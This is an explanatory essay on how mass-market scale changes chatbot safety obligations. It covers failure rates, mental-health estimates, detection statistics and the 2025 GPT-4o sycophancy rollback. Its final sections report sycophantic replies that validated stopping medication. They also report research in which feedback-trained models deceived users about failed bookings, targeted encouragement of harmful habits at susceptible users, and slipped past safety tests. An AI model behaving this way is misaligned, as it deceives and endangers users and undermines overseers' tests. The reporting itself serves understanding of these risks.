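# Frontier chatbots as mass-market products: how public scale changes safety obligations, and whether commercial pressure weakens them

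## How chatbots went from research demonstrations to mass-market products

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI offer others. The strongest chatbots run on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Students, programmers, patients and lonely people use chatbots, often every day and often for free.

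A group that included Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2025, Altman recalled that the founders meant to publish research papers and had "no plan for a product". Fidji Simo, who joined in 2025 to run the company's applications, likewise writes in *Joining OpenAI at 10* that there was never a plan for a consumer or enterprise business. The habits and safety practices of such a laboratory developed around a different kind of user from the general public.

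### Laboratory deployment and consumer products

In a laboratory deployment, the developer picks the users. When OpenAI built the text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it gave four research institutions early access to versions it had not released publicly. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the arrangement. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement, worked through a secure interface, or did both. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, and teams in Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting the model's output. OpenAI then published what it and its partners had learned. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, similarly gave selected safety researchers access to Claude from 2022,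 before it sold the model to anyone, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*.

Users like these know that the system is experimental. If it gives a false medical answer, they write the answer down and report it.

A consumer product is open to anyone. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that in the chatbot's first 24 hours, one person used it to debug code, another asked for a cookie recipe, a dermatologist asked it medical questions, and many students had it do their homework. Nobody had approved these uses or briefed the users. People return to the product, build routines around it and begin to rely on it, while the company keeps changing the underlying model.

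A chatbot can have an enormous number of users and very few independent examiners, because how widely a system is used has little to do with how much of it outsiders can examine. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release methods by that kind of openness into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. ChatGPT is only "hosted", meaning that OpenAI runs the model on its own servers and users enter prompts and read the responses. Hosting gives the developer more control, because a company can monitor a hosted model and cut off abusers, while a downloaded model is hard to track and its safety filters are easy to remove.

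### How a company trains, tests and updates a chatbot

Training a chatbot has two main stages. Google's researchers described them in unusual detail for LaMDA, a chatbot that the company kept from the public for years. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a vast body of text. Each error leads to small adjustments in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, and pre-training it on a text collection of 1.56 trillion words took almost 58 days on 1,024 specialised chips (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). A model fresh from this stage writes fluently, but it can produce vile material as well as decent material because its source text contained both.

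The next step is fine-tuning, which uses people's judgements. Google paid crowdworkers to hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, about 121,000 turns in all. Other workers rated whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and a further group marked replies that broke a list of safety rules. The researchers used these ratings to train the system to score its own draft answers. For each reply, it would write several drafts, discard those that scored badly on safety, and send the best of the rest.

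Thoppilan and colleagues found that larger models conversed better but were hardly any safer. Fine-tuning did improve safety, using human-rated data that amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training text. A chatbot's conduct therefore depends heavily on a small amount of human judgement and on what the raters are asked to reward. The researchers wanted interesting replies, and they were careful to distinguish that aim from keeping the user talking.

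OpenAI built ChatGPT with a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model tries out answers and receives a reward signal, a score that the developer derives from people's preferences. Training then makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Kahn reports that OpenAI's team first wanted a chatbot partly because a conversation supplies constant feedback on whether the model has done what the person wanted.

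Before release, developers run the model through prepared questions and ask testers to provoke it into bad answers. Google's researchers acknowledged several limits of their own testing. Most testers found common problems but missed rare ones, too many of the crowdworkers were aged 25 to 34, and the safety rules reflected American society. The method also could not detect harm that builds up slowly, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot. These limits matter little for a research prototype. But when a product has hundreds of millions of users, some will run into the rare failures, and the users will include teenagers, people in other countries and people who talk to the chatbot every night.

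A company releases a hosted chatbot by connecting the model to a website or an app, and updates it by swapping the model on its servers. Users install nothing and may not notice the change. The company can therefore repair a fault for everybody within hours, but it can introduce one just as fast. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that caused its model GPT-4o to flatter people. Simo describes OpenAI's general policy as iterative deployment: the company introduces abilities in stages, learns from real use and strengthens its safeguards as it goes, on the ground that nobody can foresee every case. As a result, part of the testing takes place on the public.

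### Three companies that held back

GPT-2 made staged release famous. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman and colleagues explain the delay by the risk that people would misuse the model for fake news, impersonation by email, and automated abuse on social media. In their account, the people at risk are mostly third parties who would read the output, and the user appears mainly as a possible wrongdoer.

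During those months OpenAI watched online forums and found people discussing misuse, few of them with much technical skill, but no direct misuse in public. The researchers pointed out, however, that capable state groups would be much harder to see. They also expected someone to eventually build an easy interface for producing text at scale, which unskilled people could then use to do harm. Altman told Stratechery in 2025 that the model was probably "totally safe" and that he regretted some of the language OpenAI had used about it.

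Google went further and did not release its chatbot at all. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for years to show the public a chatbot called Meena, later renamed LaMDA. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, executives repeatedly refused, saying at least once that the program fell short of company standards for safety and fairness. Google also tested LaMDA in Google Assistant, a product with more than 500 million monthly users, but again did not demonstrate it publicly. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released role-playing chatbots the next year. A Google spokesman later said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product "safe for people to use daily".

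Google had reasons besides safety to be cautious. Current and former employees told Fox Business that executives also feared for the company's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. When staff asked in December 2022 whether Google had missed its chance, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, cited "reputational risk" and the need for a company of Google's size to move conservatively, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

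Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* dates the first version of Claude to spring 2022 and explains that the company chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic did not want to speed up the field by showing what the newest models could do. That concern weakened as other companies released systems that narrowed the gap with Claude, and Anthropic then began offering Claude more widely.

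### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI nearly shelved ChatGPT, the product that brought chatbots to a mass market. Kahn reports that early testers did not know what to talk to it about. The company turned for a while to specialist chatbots for professionals, but those ran into trouble too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the decision to release ChatGPT publicly as close to a last resort.

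Altman remembers the release as more planned. OpenAI had finished training a much stronger model, GPT-4, in the summer of 2022 and planned to build its chatbot on it. Altman feared that releasing the new model and the new interface together would be too great a shock, so he argued for releasing the interface first with the weaker GPT-3.5. By his account, ChatGPT was itself a staged release. He was speaking more than two years later, when he had a success to explain, while Brockman spoke within weeks of the release. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, and some people outside the company suspected that this was another motive, but OpenAI told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

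ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022. In launch posts reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman called it an early demo and "very much a research release". Inside OpenAI it was called a "low-key research preview". A research preview is a public release that the developer labels experimental and uses to gather feedback. According to an account in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2023), many employees who had no direct part in the work, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. This shows that few people inside thought the day important, but not that OpenAI skipped its safety testing. Staff who did know ran a betting pool on how many people would try the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people tried it in the first five days (Willison, 2023).

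"Research preview" was an honest description of what OpenAI thought it was releasing. It stopped describing the product within a week.

Rivals moved fast, including Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed in January 2023 to invest up to $10 billion more. Its search engine, Bing, had about 3% of the market against Google's 90% or more, so Microsoft had much to gain from a new way of searching and little to lose. In February it announced a version of Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The launch in effect served as the test that found the chatbot's problems, as users soon reported wrong answers and some aggressive or disturbing conversations. Microsoft called the product a work in progress and capped the length of chats to make such conversations less likely.

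Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event, about two months after Pichai and Dean had explained why the company should hold back. Google said that it often reassesses when a product is ready, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. That may be true, but LaMDA had existed for years, and ChatGPT very likely influenced the timing at least partly.

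### From a million users to more than a billion

Companies usually report weekly active users, the number of people who use a product at least once in a given week. At OpenAI's 2025 developer conference, Altman said ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase AI* reported over 900 million in 2026, with over 50 million paying subscribers, or roughly one for every eighteen weekly users. That July, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion, seven months after the company had aimed to reach that number.

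OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September, a figure for the whole company rather than ChatGPT alone. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Monthly counts are a looser measure because they include people who open an app only once a month.

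The product can also do more for these people than it once could. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents that carry out tasks over time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese summary of the launch, says that each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, can also operate the user's own working environment, and keeps working when nobody is watching. At first only the Pro and Business Premium plans included them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). In December OpenAI opened them to people paying $20 a month, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, and they can now send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. An agent can act on its own mistake before the user has seen it, whereas a bad answer in a chat window does harm only if somebody acts on it.

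Public release at this scale raises the question of what a company owes its users that a laboratory did not owe four research partners. The company did not choose these users, cannot brief them and will never meet them, and some are children or in crisis. A second question is whether the need for users, revenue and a lead over rivals changes the company's decisions about their safety. The early record does not settle whether commercial pressure makes companies more or less cautious. Google kept LaMDA from the public partly to protect its search business, while Microsoft, which wanted to build up its own, released a chatbot within weeks of the deal.

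## How scale turns rare failures into large numbers

If something goes wrong for one user in a thousand, a laboratory with four research partners will probably never see it, but a company with a billion users should expect it to happen to a million people. The expected number of people affected is the number of users times the failure rate. If the user base grows by half while a safety team cuts the failure rate by a third, the expected number affected stays the same.

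ChatGPT has grown from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said in November 2026 that the last 200 million had arrived within 60 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of planning suicide in a given week. At that rate, the 200 million new users raised the weekly count by 300,000 people without any change in the model.

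### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

The estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives rates for three kinds of distress. The last column below applies the same rates to the user base of late 2026. This assumes the rates have stayed the same, although both the models and the users have changed.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users |
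|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

To get these rates, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to recognising each kind of conversation and had outside clinicians review its definitions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations. Until then, its investigators had searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for these conversations. One of the first signs of trouble, in March 2025, was a run of strange emails to Altman and other executives from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries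 of the universe to them.

OpenAI warns that these numbers come from an initial analysis and "may change materially" as its methods improve. It also cautions that the software looks for possible signs and does not make diagnoses. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the message column covers more than the user column because it also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan.

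*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, reports that OpenAI counts accounts, or browser cookies for people who have not logged in, so one person with two accounts counts as two users. The rates also describe a single week. The total for a year would be no higher than the weekly total if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but it could be many times higher if different people did. We cannot tell from the weekly rate alone which is closer to the truth.

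The figure that would matter most for safety is how often ChatGPT answers these people badly. OpenAI estimates that recent changes cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real traffic by 65% for suicide and for psychosis and mania, and by about 80% for emotional attachment, but it does not give the starting rates. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model gave satisfactory answers 91% of the time. The remaining 9% cannot be applied to all 1.2 million people, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its models were already getting wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The clinicians who graded the answers also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard for a satisfactory answer is somewhat unsettled.

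### Why testing before release misses rare failures

If a model fails at random on a fraction p of messages, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after n straight passes is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so that value is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

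A developer whose model has passed 10,000 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than 0.03%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 750,000 failures a day. The real number might be zero, but the developer can't tell from these tests. To bring the ceiling down to 100 failures a day, the developer would need 75 million tests without a failure.

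The figure of 2.5 billion messages is conservative. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.627 billion a day in June 2025 on the consumer plans alone. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Users Send 2.5 Billion Prompts a Day* compares a similar number with Google's average of just under 14 billion searches a day. In *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, Schwartz (2026) reports that by November 2026 Fry was saying ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached about a fifth of Google's. If Google's volume has not changed much, a fifth is about 2.8 billion a day. IT之家 explains that Fry counted only questions that triggered a web search, so ordinary requests for writing and code add to that total.

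Choosing the tests well can greatly reduce the number of failures that could go undetected. If all 10,000 clean tests concerned suicide, the 0.03% ceiling would apply only to messages on that subject. OpenAI estimates that these make up 0.05% of traffic, or 1.25 million messages a day, so the ceiling would drop from 750,000 failures a day to 375. This is the case for testing a model on hard, specific situations instead of a random sample of chat. However, the developer has to know which situations to test. OpenAI already tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it announced only in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for new models. By then, many people had already had such emergencies while talking to ChatGPT.

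In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, look for a way to predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing. An ordinary test asks the model each question once and records a pass or a fail. The researchers instead estimate the chance that a given question draws a bad answer, its "elicitation probability", for example by asking it many times. A question that draws a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but if users ask it 10,000 times, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 63%.

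Much of the risk usually comes from a few questions that are unusually likely to produce a failure, and the researchers found that the highest probability of failure rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows. Their method takes the ten highest probabilities in a small test, puts them on a logarithmic scale where the trend is roughly a straight line, and extends the line to the number of questions expected after release. They tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their worst-case forecasts for these substances, the errors leaned toward overestimating the risk, which is safer than underestimating it. The method's figure was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler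 statistical model.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than a clean test record that allows anything from zero to 750,000. The harder problem is how far the forecast has to extend. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but one day of ChatGPT traffic is 2.5 million times larger than a test of 1,000 questions. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking it would take millions to billions of queries, which they considered too expensive.

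They also assume that people will keep asking the same kinds of questions after release, although users find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to it. The method scores single answers, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Repeating a one-reply test will not detect that.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

Once the product is public, the company can search real conversations for trouble, but rare events then create a different problem, familiar from medical screening. The detector in the following example is hypothetical, and its accuracy is not a figure from OpenAI.

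If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and 0.15% of them show real signs of suicidal planning, that is 1.8 million people. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would find 1.62 million true cases and miss 180,000. It would also wrongly flag about 12 million of the other 1,198 million users. Of the about 13.6 million users flagged, roughly one in eight would show real signs of suicidal planning.

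The detector wrongly flags only 1% of the people who are fine, but there are 666 of them for every person in trouble. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14%, and a stricter detector usually misses more of the real cases. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a footnote, saying it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

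A second check on the flagged users would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same accuracy, it would leave about 1.46 million true cases and 120,000 false ones, so more than nine flags in ten would be right. The two checks together would miss 19% of the true cases, compared with 10% for the first alone. In practice, they would tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both could easily flag a novelist drafting a suicidal character's last letter.

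The accuracy the company needs depends on what it does with a flag. Showing a crisis line's number to 12 million people who do not need it will irritate some of them, but calling the police about the same people would be far more serious.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common distress is. Anyone who counted the flags in the example would report that 1.13% of users were planning suicide, more than seven times the true rate. An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false alarm rate from the share of users flagged, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. In the example, that gives (1.13% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.15%.

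The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the detector flags 1.1% of unaffected users but the analyst believes it flags 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.26%. That error of a tenth of a percentage point adds more than a million people. OpenAI's post does not give its detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much too high or too low 0.15% might be. The figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

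### What people use chatbots for

Most conversations with ChatGPT are nothing like this. Chatterji and colleagues drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages by topic, so no researcher read them. By the end of the period, practical guidance accounted for about 29% of messages, and writing and looking up information for about 24% each. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10%, and computer programming 4.2%. About 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier.

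Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play another 0.4%. This share is fairly small, as the researchers say, but at 2.6 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 50 million messages.

Surveys make personal use of chatbots look far more common than the OpenAI figures do. Gizmodo contrasts those figures with a finding by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, that about one in three teenagers uses AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. It also mentions a study in which about half of adult users had turned to a chatbot for psychological support. These results do not really conflict with OpenAI's, because the surveys count people and OpenAI counts messages. If a student sends 99 messages about homework and one about a break-up, only 1% of the student's messages are personal, but a survey would still include the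 student among those who use chatbots for personal matters. Counting people is more useful for working out who needs protection.

The message study also leaves out some of the people who matter most here. The researchers excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who gave their age as under 18, were not logged in, or had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. They had good privacy reasons for some of these exclusions. But people may well be more likely to delete a conversation about suicide than a routine one, so the true share of personal messages is probably somewhat higher than 1.9%.

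More recent data suggest that each user also faces more chances of failure. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many different tasks as at the start. If each message carries the same small risk, failures grow with the number of messages, which has risen faster than the number of users. Daily messages nearly sextupled between June 2024 and June 2025.

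More than half of users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, so a developer that tests a model mostly in English is testing it for a minority of its users. The fastest relative growth in users has been in Africa and Asia.

### Whether the chatbot causes the distress

OpenAI's estimates count people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Among 800 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in any given week, whatever software they use. OpenAI itself notes that such symptoms exist in every society and that more users will bring more of them into its conversations.

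OpenAI has a duty to respond well to people who are already suicidal when they start a chat, almost regardless of what caused their distress, and the number of such people is a fair guide to how much work it should put into doing so. It also has a duty to change its product if the product makes people ill, and for that duty the cause of users' distress matters a great deal.

Comparing users with the general population does little to show whether ChatGPT caused any of these cases. In United States government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, more than thirty times OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, several times OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania. OpenAI's figures are therefore consistent with ChatGPT having caused none of the cases.

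But the figures do not show that the product is harmless either. The surveys use direct questions and cover a year, whereas OpenAI's figures cover a week and count only what people type. Many people with schizophrenia have no visible symptoms in a given week, or never mention them to a chatbot. A product could make thousands of people worse while the weekly rate stayed far below the rate in the population.

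Some clinicians think OpenAI has understated the danger. Altman had written of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation. Some studies put them at 5% to 15% of the population. If the same share applies to ChatGPT's users, 60 to 180 million of them are prone to delusional thinking, compared with the 840,000 who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week.

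Both numbers could be right, since the clinicians' figure counts people at risk and the 0.07% counts people with visible signs. The first figure is a good reason not to treat 0.07% as the upper limit on how many people could be affected. It doesn't measure how many of those at risk come to harm, and most of them presumably use chatbots for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes and writing emails.

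The strongest evidence of actual harm so far comes from individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The details of some of these cases make it hard to believe the chatbot played no part. For instance, it told one accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. But reporters can only find cases that come to light, and nobody knows how many others there are or how many people a chatbot has talked out of a crisis.

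Better evidence would come from following people over time to see whether signs of delusion appeared before or after they began using ChatGPT heavily, because a person who is becoming ill may well start talking to it all night. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT found that the heaviest users fared worst on average, which is consistent with either order. Linking conversations to hospital admissions, with users' consent, would show whether the signs the software detects correspond to illness.

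The cleanest way to check whether a model's design contributes to delusions is an A/B test, which OpenAI already uses for other purposes. The company randomly assigns users to different versions of the model and compares what they do. If new signs of delusion appear more often with one version, that version is the likely cause, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Such a test can show whether a more flattering or talkative model leads to more delusions, but it cannot compare ChatGPT with no chatbot at all.

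A study would need about 1.2 million people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% of users, by the usual statistical standards and with a perfect detector. Few university teams could recruit that many, but for OpenAI each group would be a tenth of one percent of ChatGPT's weekly users.

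## How user approval shapes a model's behaviour

OpenAI uses A/B tests to help decide which version of a model to release to everyone, partly by comparing how much users like each version. It also uses user approval earlier, when training the model. A chatbot can therefore grow more agreeable from one update to the next even if nobody at the company wants it to flatter users. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

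### From a thumbs-up to a new default model

When OpenAI updates ChatGPT through reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals into one score for each answer (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Some signals reflect whether the answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Another reflects whether users like the answer, and draws on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Engineers decide how much weight each signal gets.

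The weight given to user approval can determine whether a candid or a flattering answer earns the higher total reward. In a made-up example, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.3 and the main reward has the remaining 0.7, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.69. If approval's weight rises to 0.4 and the main reward's falls to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The totals are equal when approval's weight is one third.

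Changes that are harmless individually can also favour flattery when combined. If one team adds a signal that tracks approval and gives it a weight of 0.2, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one. But if a second team then adds another such signal with the same weight, the flattering answer scores higher, even though each team's own test looked fine.

Training usually produces several candidate models. The company gives those that do well in prepared tests to a small number of users in an A/B test. It then looks at the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product.

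User approval also shapes a model when engineers use it to choose between candidate versions. Suppose they left thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of training and made ten candidates that differed in flattery only by chance. If users like flattery, picking the candidate they like best would still tend to select one of the more flattering ones.

### The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025

In spring 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose investigation for The New York Times drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, engineers built many versions with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely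 to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

HH combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

Before release, HH also had to go through what the company calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

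No test in the release process could confirm or refute this. OpenAI had told its models in the Model Spec not to be sycophantic, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but its pre-launch checks did not cover sycophancy. The tests a model had to pass before release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, although some expert testers were uneasy about it. The rollout began on 24 April and reached everyone on 25 April, when Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

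Complaints started at once. When a user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports of more worrying replies. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication. Another user, who had stopped taking medication, described hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

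Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to dampen the effect. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, called GG inside the company, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by restoring an older version.

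The HH version was public for only a few days before OpenAI withdrew it, so it cannot explain most of the mental health crises that people had while using ChatGPT that year. The strange emails to Altman had already begun in March, and Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, started discussing suicide with ChatGPT that month. If flattery contributed to such cases, much of it came from versions that OpenAI did not withdraw.

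### Where OpenAI and the newspaper differ

OpenAI and the Times agree that users liked HH in testing, that some staff had misgivings, and that the company launched it anyway. They differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

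Both statements could be literally true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had talked about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But it matters which description is closer to the truth, because a manager can overrule a vague dislike of a model's style in good faith, while overruling a specific warning about something the company's own rules forbid is much harder to excuse.

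The accounts also differ in how much they emphasize commercial measures. OpenAI attributes the launch to "positive signals" from users who tried the model and lists usage patterns among its A/B test measures. The Times's sources are more specific, saying that daily return visits had by then become an important measure for the product team. Higher return rates may simply mean that a product is useful, and neither OpenAI nor the Times reports how much they affected the final decision.

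The newspaper reports that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI is more cautious in its published explanation, calling its findings an early assessment and suggesting that several changes combined to cause the fault. It also described the restored version, GG, as more balanced. GG was more balanced than HH, but OpenAI did not mention that GG also flattered users.

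I trust OpenAI's account most where the company admits fault, since it has little reason to invent its own failures. The newspaper relied partly on anonymous employees, but several of them agree on the main points. Neither account identifies who approved the launch, which is one of the open questions Georgetown Law lists.

OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and other behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to offer users an optional early trial in some cases, and to announce even small updates publicly. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

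There is some later evidence of a technical change. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a system card (a developer's report on a model's safety testing) that covers both the rollback and a training reward signal aimed at sycophancy. Such a signal uses the same training process to discourage flattery. In the business-plan example, if approval has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.75 and the candid one 0.65. A flattery penalty of more than 0.1 would put the candid answer ahead, provided the software can detect flattery when it scores an answer.

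### Experiments that train models on approval

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show how much harm training on user approval alone can do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tried to isolate this effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings.

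Researchers set up four kinds of conversation. In one, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as drug use. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The other two were about political opinions and advice on whether to do something risky. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging the harmful habits, agreeing with extreme political views, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

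The researchers then made the users more realistic. In the conversations about harmful habits, they had only 2% of users reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to identify the 2% from details in the conversation and encouraged only them.

Average approval scores don't prevent a model from learning to give a small group of users encouragement instead of sound advice. Suppose sound advice earns an approval score of 0.5 from everyone, while encouragement earns 0.9 from 2% of users and 0.3 from the rest. A model that must treat all users alike does best by giving sound advice, because encouraging everyone would average only about 0.31. A model that can tell the groups apart can average 0.508 by encouraging only the 2%. Training would reward this 0.008 gain, though nobody looking at an overall satisfaction score would notice it.

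Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also didn't detect the bad behaviour. The models' scores often barely changed even when every user rewarded it, and there was no difference when only 2% of users did.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

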